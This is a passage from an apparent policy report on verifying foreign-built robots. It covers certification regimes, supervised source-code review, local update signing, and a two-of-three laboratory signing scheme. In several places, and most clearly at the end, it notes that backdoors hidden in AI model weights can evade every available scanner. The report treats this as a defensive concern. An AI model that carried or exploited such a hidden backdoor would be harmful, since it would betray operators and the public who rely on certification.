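The planned American label, the Cyber Trust Mark, excludes equipment on the Covered List. UL Solutions, the American testing company chosen to lead the program, withdrew in December 2025 after the FCC began investigating its ties to China. The FCC had already barred laboratories controlled by foreign adversaries from testing electronics for the US market. In both cases, the FCC objected to the organizations' foreign ties rather than to a faulty test.

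Buyers of industrial equipment often ask suppliers to meet IEC 62443, a set of standards for securing the computers that run factories and utilities. It covers how a company develops its products, how the products control access, and how the operator divides its network. China has adopted parts of it as national standards, so an American and a Chinese engineer could check a motor controller against nearly the same requirements. But neither government has to accept the findings of the other's engineer, and the standards have no test for backdoors in model weights.

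China has its own voluntary certification for robots. In early 2026, a committee under its industry ministry published a framework for humanoid standards that covers parts, complete robots, AI models and safety. The framework is mostly a plan for standards that haven't been written yet. China also judges suppliers by their governments. In security reviews of purchases for critical infrastructure, it considers whether politics could interrupt supply. In 2023 it barred operators of such infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron, citing security problems it didn't describe.

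| Arrangement | Who examines the product | Do rival governments accept the result? | Does it cover model weights? | Does it consider the supplier's government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Licensed laboratory and national agency | China and Russia aren't members | Not specifically | No, but members can refuse a certificate |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Usually the maker | Only the EU relies on it | Unclear | Regulators may |
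| EU Machinery Regulation | Usually the maker | Only the EU relies on it | Only if a model performs a safety function | No |
| Consumer labels | Maker or laboratory | Only under specific agreements | Not specifically | The US label does |
| IEC 62443 | Often a private certifier | They share standards but needn't accept certificates | No | No |
| Chinese robot certification and standards | Chinese certifiers | Not in place of their own approvals | The planned standards include models | Separate purchasing reviews do |

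IEC 62443 is probably the most useful standard for the utility to ask a supplier for today, because it addresses careless engineering in industrial equipment. None of these arrangements would show whether a foreign government could order the maker to misuse its access.

### Independent laboratories and supervised source code

A laboratory that neither the maker nor its government controls could read the source code and publish its conclusions. Makers usually propose a secure room where reviewers can read the code but not copy it. Microsoft opened a center for this in Beijing in 2016, and the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky opened one in Zurich in 2018. Huawei accepted closer scrutiny at its British evaluation center.

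Governments don't always trust companies that make these arrangements. Beijing has continued to replace Windows on government computers. The US Commerce Department banned sales of Kaspersky software in June 2024, although the company had moved some of its data processing to Switzerland and offered to let outsiders verify its products. The department's main concern was Russia's legal power over the company, which a review of the code can't remove.

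Cost is a smaller obstacle if many buyers share a review. The Pentagon's drone program quotes at least $5,000 to assess one component. At that price, reviewing the Ohio-built robot's estimated 24 firmware updates a year would cost $120,000. One utility couldn't justify that, but 100 buyers could pay $1,200 each. The true cost would probably be higher, because a drone assessment isn't a full review of source code.

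Trade secrets are harder to deal with. A robot maker's walking software may be its main advantage over rivals, and a reviewer who reads it could later work for one of them. A reading room reduces the risk of copying, but reviewers also need to rebuild the program to check that it matches the one in the robot. The maker could let them do this on an isolated computer it supplies, but then they would have to trust that computer.

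Governments may also withhold information. The Chinese government could treat a robot's code as sensitive, particularly if the maker also supplies the military, and forbid the maker to show it to foreigners. A government that suspects a part may refuse to tell the laboratory why, because the explanation could expose an intelligence source, and the laboratory would then have to search without knowing what to look for.

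### Local control of keys and updates

The utility could also limit the maker's power to change the robot by holding updates on its own server until someone had reviewed them, much as Ruter planned to do for its buses.

A locally held signing key is a stronger measure. If the robot's legs accepted new firmware only when both the maker and a laboratory in Ohio had signed it, an order from Beijing to the maker would no longer be enough to change the firmware. This is already partly possible on the American computer, an NVIDIA Jetson, because Jetsons let the company that builds a device install its own key. Doing the same on the closed computer that controls walking would be harder, because its maker would have to add the second check and the utility would have to believe that it worked.

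TikTok's "Project Texas" was probably the largest attempt at local control. The American company Oracle was to store US users' data, review TikTok's source code and build the app from it. TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion on the project. The US government still rejected the plan, partly because it doubted that anyone could monitor so much frequently changing code. A robot's firmware is much smaller and changes less often, so this rejection is only weak evidence against a similar plan for robots.

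Local control has risks besides slower security fixes. Someone who steals the local key removes the extra protection. The maker may refuse to honor its warranty, or to pay for an accident, if another organization can block its updates. For a single robot, the utility would do better to hold updates on its own server and share a laboratory with other buyers than to guard a key itself.

### When a government can compel the certifier

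A certifier also answers to a government. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST approved a method of generating random numbers called Dual_EC_DRBG. A year later, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret that let them predict the numbers. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the National Security Agency had planted this weakness, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014. By then, laboratories had certified products that used it. They may have done so honestly, because the products did follow the standard.

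Choosing a certifier from a neutral country wouldn't guarantee its independence. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it.

A certifier's findings can also help an attacker. Since 2021, China has required companies to report vulnerabilities in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, often before a fix exists. The EU's 24-hour reporting rule covers only vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. A laboratory that finds a serious flaw in a widely used robot may therefore give a government a way to break into every unit.

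Buyers could reduce their dependence on any one government by requiring signatures from several laboratories. Some software update systems already work this way. If three laboratories under different governments reviewed each update and one government compelled its laboratory to cheat, that laboratory's signature alone would not be enough to approve the update.

| Signatures the robot requires | Could the compelled laboratory get a harmful update approved? | Could it block a needed fix? |
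|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | Yes | No |
| Any two of three | No | No |
| All three | No | Yes |

The best rule here is to require agreement from two of three laboratories, provided no more than one is dishonest or incompetent. The laboratories should also come from countries that don't cooperate closely on intelligence, or one government might influence more than one of them. Laboratories from rival countries are useful because an American laboratory, for example, has little motive to hide a Chinese backdoor. Getting all three to review the same code would be difficult, since the maker would have to show each of them its trade secrets.

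Signatures from several laboratories protect against a dishonest laboratory, but not against a backdoor that none of them knows how to find. They would work reasonably well for firmware, which reviewers can read and rebuild. For model weights, all three laboratories could honestly run the best available scanners, miss the same backdoor and sign the file.
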